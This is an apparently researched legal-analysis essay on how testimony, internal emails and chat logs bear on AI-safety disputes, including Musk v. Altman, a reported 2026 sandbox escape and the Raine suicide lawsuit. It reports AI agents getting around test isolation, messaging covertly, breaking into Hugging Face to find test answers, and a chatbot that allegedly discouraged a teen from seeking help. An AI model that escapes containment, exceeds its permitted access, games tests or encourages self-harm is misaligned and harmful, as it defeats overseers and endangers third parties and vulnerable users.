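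Murati then sent the model through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory. On that account, the episode is evidence that a chief executive gave a senior colleague wrong information about whether a safety review was required, but not that a model was released without one. The review may have happened only because she checked. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

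She also had competing loyalties. She now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. In November 2023 she publicly supported Altman's return, but The Verge (2026) reported that she had earlier supplied much of the material behind his removal, including screenshots of messages.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, included those screenshots in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors. He accused Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and gave Murati's account of the model, GPT-4 Turbo, its own section. The memo seems to corroborate her testimony strongly, though that depends on its sources, which OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy had asked Sutskever about at his deposition in October 2025. A partial record of his answers is public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

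Sutskever agreed that every screenshot in the GPT-4 Turbo section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, and Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

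Other parts of the memo had even weaker sources. It alleged that Altman had lost his earlier job running Y Combinator, a startup investor, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. The memo also named people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so.

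Murati's and Sutskever's accounts of GPT-4 Turbo are therefore barely independent of each other. Sutskever gave better evidence about his own dealings with Altman. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman. In his deposition, however, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. He told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. That opinion deserves some weight because Sutskever was the company's chief scientist, but it concerns the effect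 of Altman's management, not the review of any particular model.

Within days of voting to remove Altman, Sutskever signed a letter asking for his return. He explained that he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, which is consistent with his still believing what he had written in the memo. He had founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but he still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. One of those lawyers told him not to reveal what the stake was worth. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) puts it at $4 billion in November 2023, based on executives' text messages. Because Sutskever had that much to lose if Musk won, his criticism is more credible than it would be from a rival with no shares.

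### Why the board dismissed Altman

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the nonprofit's board in 2018 and resigned after Altman's return. Jurors saw parts of her video deposition on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) described her as nervous and sometimes halting. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

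In deposition excerpts that Heath published, a lawyer raised six incidents with McCauley, and she agreed that each had added to the board's concerns. Three involved safety reviews.

| Alleged incident | How McCauley could know |
|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Took part in the board's discussions |
| He said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Could know what he told directors; needed the safety board's records to know whether it was true |
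| He did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that had gone ahead without the safety board's review | Knew whether he had told directors; learned of the missed review from others |
| He did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Was on the board at the time |
| He claimed McCauley had said another director, Helen Toner, should obviously leave | Knew what she herself had said; heard of his claim from others |
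| He said lawyers had decided that GPT-4 Turbo did not need review | Saw screenshots |

McCauley was a good witness to what Altman told directors but a weaker one to what happened in the reviews. The India test involved both. Microsoft had run it through its search engine, Bing, as *The New York Times* reported in 2024, so Microsoft was at least partly responsible for the missed review. The directors complained that Altman had kept it from them. The form of the questions also matters, because the lawyer described each incident, supplying words such as "misrepresentation", and McCauley mostly answered "yes".

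Toner, an AI policy researcher, gave similar reasons for the dismissal. She said there had been "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). In her deposition she described efforts to add a safety expert to the board, with candidates including the prominent safety researchers Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks. She agreed that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock, and recalled that he generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. This was direct evidence, because she had taken part in the discussions. The witnesses could only infer whether Altman was delaying the decision to avoid oversight, which would be harder to defend than a chief executive's legitimate preference for directors with business experience.

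OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that Toner favoured a competitor. Under Eddy's questioning, Sutskever recalled an October 2023 article by Toner that praised Anthropic. He also described talks, on the weekend after the dismissal, about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders take over. He thought Toner had been the most supportive director, but did not know whether she or Anthropic had started the talks. His account might affect how far a juror trusted Toner's judgment of Altman, but it has no bearing on whether Altman told the board about the test in India.

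According to OpenAI's March 2024 announcement, the law firm WilmerHale, hired by a committee of new directors, found that the old board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Sutskever testified that he was too removed from it to judge its integrity. The finding can be consistent with McCauley's testimony, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety reviews without believing that the company's products are dangerous.

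### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo confronted him with testimony from former directors and executives who had called him dishonest. Altman described himself as "an honest and trustworthy business person", said he had not known about some of the accusations, and blamed part of the conflict on "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

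Altman's denial concerns his intentions, which he knows better than anyone else but also has the strongest reason to lie about. Murati's testimony concerned whether what he told her was accurate. A juror could have believed both of them, because a busy executive can misunderstand a lawyer's advice and pass it on wrongly. Proving that he lied would require evidence of what he knew when he spoke to Murati, such as an earlier message from Kwon telling him that the model needed review. Several unrelated false statements would also make honest error less likely. The directors made this argument when they cited a "pattern", and its strength depends on how many of the incidents have independent support.

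### Safety staff and an outside expert

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, to describe how the company's priorities had changed. She testified that OpenAI had eliminated both of its teams working on long-term safety, and that about half of her own team left although they could have looked for other jobs there, according to SarkariForms. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work. Campbell had first-hand knowledge of her own team, but OpenAI's organisation charts and budgets could help show whether the company had moved the work elsewhere.

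Cross-examination complicated Campbell's evidence. She had signed the 2023 letter asking for Altman's return because, she said, she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that its approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this her "speculative opinion", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The comparison undercut Musk's claim to be a defender of safety, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI was careful, since a company can be safer than its competitor and still fall short of reasonable care.

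Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified for the company about a staff meeting in 2018, around the time Musk left. Musk wanted to race ahead of Google, and Achiam told him that a race to build artificial general intelligence was an "unsafe proposition". Achiam said Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk testified that he might have said something like "don't be a jackass", but denied calling anyone a jackass.

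Achiam was describing something said directly to him, and the trophy suggests that his colleagues knew the story long before the lawsuit. The jury heard about the trophy but never saw it (The Verge, 2026). Musk's lawyers countered by asking about Achiam's finances. He held millions of dollars in OpenAI shares and had sold more than $10 million worth (Lopatto, 2026). Achiam also spoke in support of Altman's leadership. His 2018 argument with Musk mattered because Musk presented himself as someone who had always put safety first, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI reviewed GPT-4 Turbo five years later.

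The jury heard one independent expert on AI, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reported that the judge barred him from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe", over Molo's objection. Russell still described risks such as cyberattacks, and a tension between racing to build general intelligence and making it safe. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* reported that OpenAI's lawyers established on cross-examination that he had not evaluated the company's own safety policies. He had explained why a company might cut corners, but had offered no evidence that OpenAI did.

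### A verdict about dates

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow its decision. Federal judges decide many claims about trusts and restitution themselves, but they may ask a jury for its opinion. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Coinlive quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

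The jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline for both the charitable trust and restitution claims. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim (Field, 2026, *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman*).

A statute of limitations limits how long a plaintiff has to sue. That period may not start until the plaintiff discovers the wrongdoing or has enough information that they should have. Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. He sued in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew or should have known of the alleged wrongdoing before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if he knew or should have known before August 2022.

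Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. But Altman had sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His deposition also hurt his case, because he had testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017. In January the judge found this evidence mixed enough to need a trial, and the jury then resolved the dispute in OpenAI's favour.

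The testimony about safety had almost nothing to do with when Musk became suspicious. Murati and the directors mostly described events from 2022 and 2023, and the jurors could settle the timing without deciding whether Altman had lied to anyone. The Decoder (2026) reported that their verdict form covered only the time limits. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose either, although the jury had heard a good deal about it. For example, a forensic accountant testified for the defence that all of Musk's donations had gone towards the nonprofit's mission, according to Local News Matters.

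The verdict therefore does not clear OpenAI of neglecting safety, and Musk's loss is no reason to disbelieve Murati, Altman's chief technology officer. She testified that she thought Altman had given her false information about a safety review, and at least one director testified that three such episodes were among her reasons for removing him. The judge made no finding that these accounts were true, and no witness showed that a model had harmed anyone because OpenAI skipped a review.

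Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts correct errors of law but rarely overturn findings of fact, and when someone should have become suspicious is largely a question of fact. Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* quotes law professor Shubha Ghosh saying that such rulings can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance". Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial over the charity, in which safety would again be a side issue. The judge also left some of Musk's other claims, including alleged antitrust violations, for a second phase of the case, but none of them concerns safety reviews.

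A filing deadline can bar claims by employees and investors in the same way. Someone who suspects that a company is hiding a safety problem may want to wait for proof, but a court can decide that the time limit began when the suspicion arose. The usual justification for these deadlines is that witnesses forget and companies delete messages, so a defendant may not have a fair chance to answer an old accusation.

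### What an oath adds

Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a post on X, partly because witnesses who lie under oath about something important risk prosecution for perjury. The court's power to compel answers may matter more. Murati had publicly backed Altman's return in 2023, but in her deposition she disclosed a complaint that she had left out of her public statements. Cross-examination can also make an accusation more accurate. Sutskever's memo presented the GPT-4 Turbo episode as a lie by Altman, but Eddy's questions revealed that Sutskever had never checked the story with Kwon.

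Sworn testimony can also be useful in later cases. If Murati could not appear at a future trial, a court might admit her deposition against OpenAI because the company's lawyers had a chance to question her. OpenAI could object that, in a dispute over a charity, its lawyers had little reason to ask her whether a model was safe.

Sworn testimony is still limited by the witness's memory. Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the events and could not remember what a fellow director had said to prompt the memo, or exactly when he had left OpenAI. When Eddy asked how he had obtained a screenshot of texts between Altman and Brockman, he did not remember. She then asked whether it had come from Murati, and he replied, "Oh, I think they came from Mira Murati, yes." Her suggestion may have revived a real memory, or he may have accepted a plausible answer.

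Almost every important witness in this case had a financial or competitive interest. Musk, Murati and Sutskever all had companies that competed with OpenAI, while Altman and Achiam had careers at OpenAI to protect. Such interests do not make testimony false, but they make details that someone without a stake could confirm more valuable.

Relevance also limited what the jury could learn. Each side had a fixed amount of time with a witness. Sutskever's lawyer allowed seven hours and repeatedly complained that questions about the board's conduct wasted them. Neither Musk nor OpenAI needed to establish what the safety board would have found if it had examined the model tested in India. A lawyer for someone injured by that model would have asked mostly about that, starting with the safety board's own records.

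## Internal emails, messages and test schedules

A message written before a decision went wrong can be better evidence than a witness's memory of the decision two years later, because the writer did not yet know the outcome and was usually not writing for a court. But colleagues leave out what they all already know, so an outsider can easily misread a short exchange about a launch date.

Reporters have described emails in which OpenAI employees warned executives before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has published its own long account of the incident. Neither account is sworn testimony, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI was careless.

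### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which work through a task on their own, inside a "sandbox" that was supposed to keep them off the internet. It also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were trying to solve their test questions, partly by finding the answers. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the activity. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

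The company's staff had seen signs of trouble well before then.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Staff did not yet understand what this meant for containment |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
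| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led responders back to the tests | OpenAI began stopping them and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

### The employees' emails

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the article, 杨 (2026) reported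 that, according to the employees, the company then added no further security procedures.

The reporters saw the messages, so there is little reason to doubt the exchange took place. The claim that nothing followed depends on two unnamed employees, who might not have known about every change the security team made.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that its security work needed to improve faster and said that it had slowed some AI development, according to 杨. In the reply, he did not confirm or dispute what the executives wrote.

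### From the warning to the break-in

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to connect the emails to its own losses. Courts generally ask whether a careful company would have foreseen harm of the same general kind, so Hugging Face would not need to show that the employees had predicted an attack on it. The subject of the emails fits what happened well, because the employees complained about monitoring during tests, and the models escaped during tests that OpenAI's main monitors did not cover.

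The timing is less certain. OpenAI began training the research model behind the break-in during May or June, so emails sent "months before" July may have been about earlier models. The executives were also discussing models due for release, which this one was not. The dates and model names in the full emails would help settle this. Older complaints would be weaker evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, but a warning about office security would not have alerted anyone that a model might escape from a test.

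Hugging Face would also have to find out who received the emails. 杨 relayed that, according to OpenAI employees, president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the daily decisions about security. That does not establish that either man saw this warning. The recipient's role matters because some executives can only pass a complaint along, not delay a test. After the incident, OpenAI decided it needed clearer rules on who could stop a run.

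OpenAI already had a precaution available in the form of automated monitors that read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company used these monitors on many of its large training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that monitoring the tests was impossible, though it could argue that doing so would have taken too much computing power and time.

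Whether the executives refused this precaution depends on what the employees had asked for. The executives answered that tests had to move quickly. If the employees wanted OpenAI to suspend testing, the executives were refusing a major delay. Their answer looks much worse if the employees wanted monitors that could run alongside the tests, because the company would have been rejecting an easy precaution to protect a date it might have met anyway.

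Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company had already used lessons from the incident to improve that system's ability to detect this behaviour, so the version available in the spring might have caught less. Someone would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a test and let the test continue.

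That decision may be stronger evidence of carelessness than the emails. It is dated, it concerns the same series of tests, and OpenAI has admitted it. The decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after responders found that an internal service had been compromised, may also be stronger evidence than the emails. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and that the agents later escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The late-May sighting makes the first claim harder to defend, because someone at the company knew that agents were exchanging messages and getting online.

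### What a test schedule can prove

Schedules can show that a company was in a hurry even when nobody admitted it in an email. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, three people described pressure on safety staff to speed up a new procedure for catastrophic risks to meet leadership's May launch date. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

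The party is weak evidence because companies plan launches before testing ends, and they can cancel a party. A lawyer would learn more from successive versions of the test plan, which would show when managers fixed the launch date and what changed afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, the first plan allows 20 working days for biological risk tests. Managers then bring the launch forward, and the next plan allows five. If the company ran the same tests on four times as many machines, the shorter schedule is weak evidence of rushed testing. But if the logs show that reviewers approved the model while a third of the tests were still running, the plaintiff has evidence of a rushed decision without proving what anyone was thinking.

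### Getting the messages into court

A judge would almost certainly exclude the *Times* headline from any suit over harm done by OpenAI's agents, although Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted it would be "Exhibit One" (Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The article is a reporter's account of what other people wrote, and a party that wants to prove an email's contents normally has to produce the email.

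A company must preserve relevant emails and other records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and California courts ask whether a suit was probable. Until then, it may delete old messages under an ordinary retention policy. OpenAI almost certainly knew that a suit was possible after 20 July, when it learned that its models had probably broken into another company. Lawyers at that stage usually issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to stop deleting anything relevant.

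In discovery, the plaintiff sends written requests for records, and the company normally has 30 days to respond. A good request names people, a subject and a period, and covers chat applications as well as email. For example, a plaintiff might request messages about monitoring between the testing staff and particular executives from January to July 2026. Federal judges weigh the likely value of the records against the burden of finding them.

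OpenAI would have secrets to protect, including details of security flaws that an attacker could use. Judges use protective orders to limit who may read such documents, sometimes to outside lawyers and experts. These orders do not stop a jury from seeing the documents later, although a judge may close part of a hearing or black out technical passages.

The plaintiff must also authenticate each message by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. This is usually easy when the company produced the message from its own servers. The sender or recipient can identify it, and metadata can confirm when it was sent. Screenshots like those in Ilya Sutskever's memo cause more trouble because they can leave out the surrounding messages.

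If records have disappeared, federal judges first ask whether the company took reasonable steps to keep them and whether anyone can recover them. If the loss hurt the other side, a judge can order a proportionate remedy, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The harshest penalties, including telling jurors to assume that the lost messages were damaging, require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. California judges can also punish the loss of evidence, but state law protects companies that lose electronic records through routine, good-faith operations.

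Automatic deletion of messages can count against a company at trial. Google's staff let internal chats disappear after 24 hours while Epic Games's antitrust case against the company was under way. At the 2023 trial, the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

OpenAI's incident raises a smaller version of this problem. When engineers rebuilt the compromised service in July, they cleared the agents' message board. But the company preserved the old service's storage, so a plaintiff could probably still obtain the messages.

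### Whose words count against the company

The hearsay rule would not stop a plaintiff from using employees' emails solely to show notice, meaning that executives received a warning. The judge would tell jurors to consider the emails only for that purpose.

It is harder to use the same emails to prove that monitoring really was poor, and federal and California courts may differ on whether to admit them for that purpose. The federal rule on employees' statements could allow them whatever the sender's rank. California's rule is a bigger obstacle because it requires that the sender had authority to speak for the company. Judges there look at the person's position and responsibilities, and an engineer complaining to a superior will often not meet the requirement.

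| Evidence | Federal court | California state court |
|---|---|---|
| The emails, to show that executives had a warning | Admissible | Admissible |
| The emails, to prove that monitoring was poor | Usually admissible if monitoring was part of the authors' jobs | Usually needs another exception or the authors' own testimony |
| The executives' reply | Usually admissible | Usually admissible if they had authority to speak for the company on testing |
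| OpenAI's published incident report | Admissible against OpenAI | Admissible against OpenAI |
| The *Times* article, to prove what the emails contained | Usually excluded | Usually excluded |

A plaintiff in California has ways around the narrower rule. Employees can testify about what they saw, and if one of them plays down the problem, the court can admit that person's earlier email as proof of what it describes. Test logs and incident tickets may qualify as business records if staff made them routinely and at the time of the events, but a one-off email from a worried engineer generally does not.

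A company's own published words are easier to use, so small differences in wording matter. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The summary's wording comes close to an admission that staff fell short, whereas "could" means only that a faster response was possible. OpenAI's lawyers would emphasise the words about hindsight.

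### When lawyers take part in the safety review

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, but does not protect the underlying facts. A safety engineer could decline to reveal what she told OpenAI's lawyer about a failed test, but would still have to answer questions about the test itself.

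Many internal messages mix legal and business matters. To decide whether such a message is privileged, federal courts in California look at the primary purpose of the message, while the state's courts look at the main purpose of the relationship between the lawyer and the company. Copying a lawyer on an email does not make it privileged. A company would also struggle to claim privilege over a safety review that its published framework requires before every release, because it would have done the review even if it expected no lawsuit.

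Investigations after an incident have more protection from disclosure, since lawyers often direct them in preparation for litigation. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, "to assist counsel". The published report is not secret, but OpenAI could try to withhold drafts and interview notes. It might not succeed. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

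A company can also lose the privilege. If it defends a decision to skip a review by arguing that its lawyers approved, it usually has to disclose their advice. The privilege also does not cover advice that a client sought in order to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied that exception to messages in which Meta's lawyers had allegedly advised researchers to block or alter findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice and denied that it had deleted any research.

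### Fixes made after the harm

OpenAI made many changes after July. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline environments for training and testing, and attempts by its strongest models to break out of them. Federal and California evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using such fixes to prove that OpenAI was negligent in not making them earlier, because companies might otherwise delay repairs that could be taken as admissions of fault.

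The rule has limits. If OpenAI claimed that better isolation had not been feasible in July, the plaintiff could cite the October version in response. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products, although the federal rule does. The rule also covers only steps taken after the harm. OpenAI tightened access on 5 and 6 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could ask a jury to consider why the company did no more then.

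The federal appeals court for the western states distinguished a report analysing an accident from a repair in a 1989 case about an air crash in Bali. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning is hard to classify under this approach. A jury might hear the estimate because it is analysis, but it also reveals that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which the jury might not be allowed to treat as proof of fault. A judge could let an expert present the estimate without mentioning the new monitoring policy.

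### What senior managers knew

Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff for a loss, and in California a plaintiff has to meet a higher standard of proof to win them than for ordinary damages. One ground is malice, which includes despicable conduct in which the defendant knew it was endangering others' rights or safety and deliberately carried on.

A company generally has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent" had the guilty state of mind, or authorised or approved the conduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent as someone with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. Supervising other employees is not enough. The responders who let the test continue on 27 June would probably not qualify. Brockman is an officer, and Stuckey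 may well set policy on security.

This is why it matters who received the emails. The public record so far shows that senior people heard about a general weakness, while more junior people saw the specific danger. For punitive damages, a plaintiff would want a message showing that a senior person knew of the specific danger, such as a note telling an executive in June that agents were already getting online. OpenAI would cite its sandbox, which it had tested before the incident, as evidence that it was not indifferent to the risk.

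Marcus expects punitive damages against OpenAI to be high and compares the emails with the Ford Pinto scandal. In the Pinto case, decided on appeal in 1981, Ford's managers knew from crash tests about the dangerous fuel system defect that later burned the plaintiff, and the available fixes cost only a few dollars per car. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The OpenAI emails, as the *Times* describes them, were less specific, because they complained of poor monitoring but did not identify a way for the models to escape.

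### Meta's research before two juries

Lawyers showed juries Meta's internal records in two trials of the company in early 2026. In the Los Angeles trial, a young woman known in court as K.G.M. claimed that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. According to an internal Meta document her lawyers showed jurors, the company had to bring teenagers in as "tweens" to win them over. Her lawyers also used Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that parental supervision had little connection with whether teenagers could control their use of social media. Because Meta had recommended parental controls to worried families, the survey was useful evidence that the company knew these controls might not be enough.

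On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%. It also found malice, oppression or fraud, and awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta had argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties came mainly from her home life. After the verdict, it said it would appeal.

In the New Mexico case, the state's attorney general sued Meta under consumer protection law, accusing it of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms for children. Internal documents were valuable there because they contrasted with what the company had said publicly. On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal this verdict too. The judge was to decide, without a jury, the state's separate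 claim that Meta had created a public nuisance.

The Los Angeles jury was compensating one person, while New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, and the jury there counted tens of thousands. The New Mexico penalty was more than 60 times the total Los Angeles award, but this difference is a poor guide to which set of documents was worse. K.G.M. also had to prove that the apps had contributed to her own illness. Meta's research could not establish that, so her lawyers needed evidence about her life and medical history, much as families suing over chatbots rely on records of the user's conversations.

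Meta's researchers had studied the product's users, and their findings circulated inside the company while people were still using the product. The warnings at OpenAI came from staff who feared a gap in the company's testing. A jury might find those warnings as persuasive as Meta's findings, but it would have to infer more to link them to the harm.

### Would staff write less down?

A defence lawyer could argue that the two employees' emails show a healthy company, because staff felt able to challenge top executives in writing and the executives answered. The lawyer could add that if juries treat every such exchange as proof of guilt, managers will tell people to raise concerns by phone, and the next engineer who spots a danger will leave no record for colleagues to find.

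Meta provides some evidence for this fear. In September 2021, after newspapers published the company's leaked research on teenagers, Mark Zuckerberg wrote an internal email that later became public through the New Mexico case. He wondered whether Meta should change how it studied social problems, and noted that Apple seemed to do little such research and attracted less criticism.

Courts have mostly rejected the argument that safety reviews should be kept secret because disclosure would discourage companies from holding them. In 1992 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to let a cruise line withhold its routine safety discussions from an injured worker. It reasoned that companies would continue to hold such discussions because preventing accidents is cheaper than paying for them. That is plausible for a shipping line, which sees the same kinds of injury every year. An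 AI developer deciding whether to look for a danger that has never harmed anyone has less reason to expect the search to save money.

Dismissals, like lawsuits, can make staff cautious. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed them from safety and alignment jobs in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which conduct was still acceptable. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes punishing them for speaking out about safety and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

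Writing less would also hurt the company in court. A plaintiff could still use alerts, test logs and former employees' testimony to show that a danger existed. But the company would lack messages showing that a manager took an objection seriously and paid for another round of tests.

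## Chat logs and safety flags in injury lawsuits

Chatbot companies store conversations, so they would have records of what their products told people even if engineers stopped putting their worries in writing. Automated classifiers also score messages for signs of self-harm or violence. A message that scores high enough gets a "flag", which may block a reply, send the account to a human reviewer or only add an entry to a database.

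Injured people and bereaved families have based lawsuits on these records. None of the suits described here had reached a jury by early December 2026, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what went wrong are still allegations.

### The chat record in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, follows the conversations from homework in September 2024 to suicide methods by January 2025. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out, and days before his death it offered to draft a suicide note.

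The logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. The hearsay rule is unlikely to exclude its replies, because the rule covers statements by people, and the Raines are offering the replies to show how the product behaved. If their lawyers read only the worst passages to a jury, OpenAI can have the surrounding conversation read too.

Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to totals in the complaint reported by Fortune (2025). These totals need careful reading because ChatGPT's replies tend to be longer than a user's messages, and a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Tech Policy Press reports that 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, so the classifier rated the other 196 at 50% or lower. The 23 are the best evidence that OpenAI could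 detect the danger, though they do not establish that any employee saw it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines also argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI relied on the same logs, in which Adam described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. He also wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

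A hundred referrals to help would count for a lot if ChatGPT had otherwise refused to discuss suicide, but for less if it gave a referral and then answered the question anyway. To tell which happened, a jury would have to read the exchanges in order, particularly those from the last weeks.

### Changes to the rules on self-harm

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to argue that OpenAI had weakened its protections on purpose. Their evidence includes the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. According to the complaint, OpenAI originally programmed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed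 content and told the model to take extra care instead.

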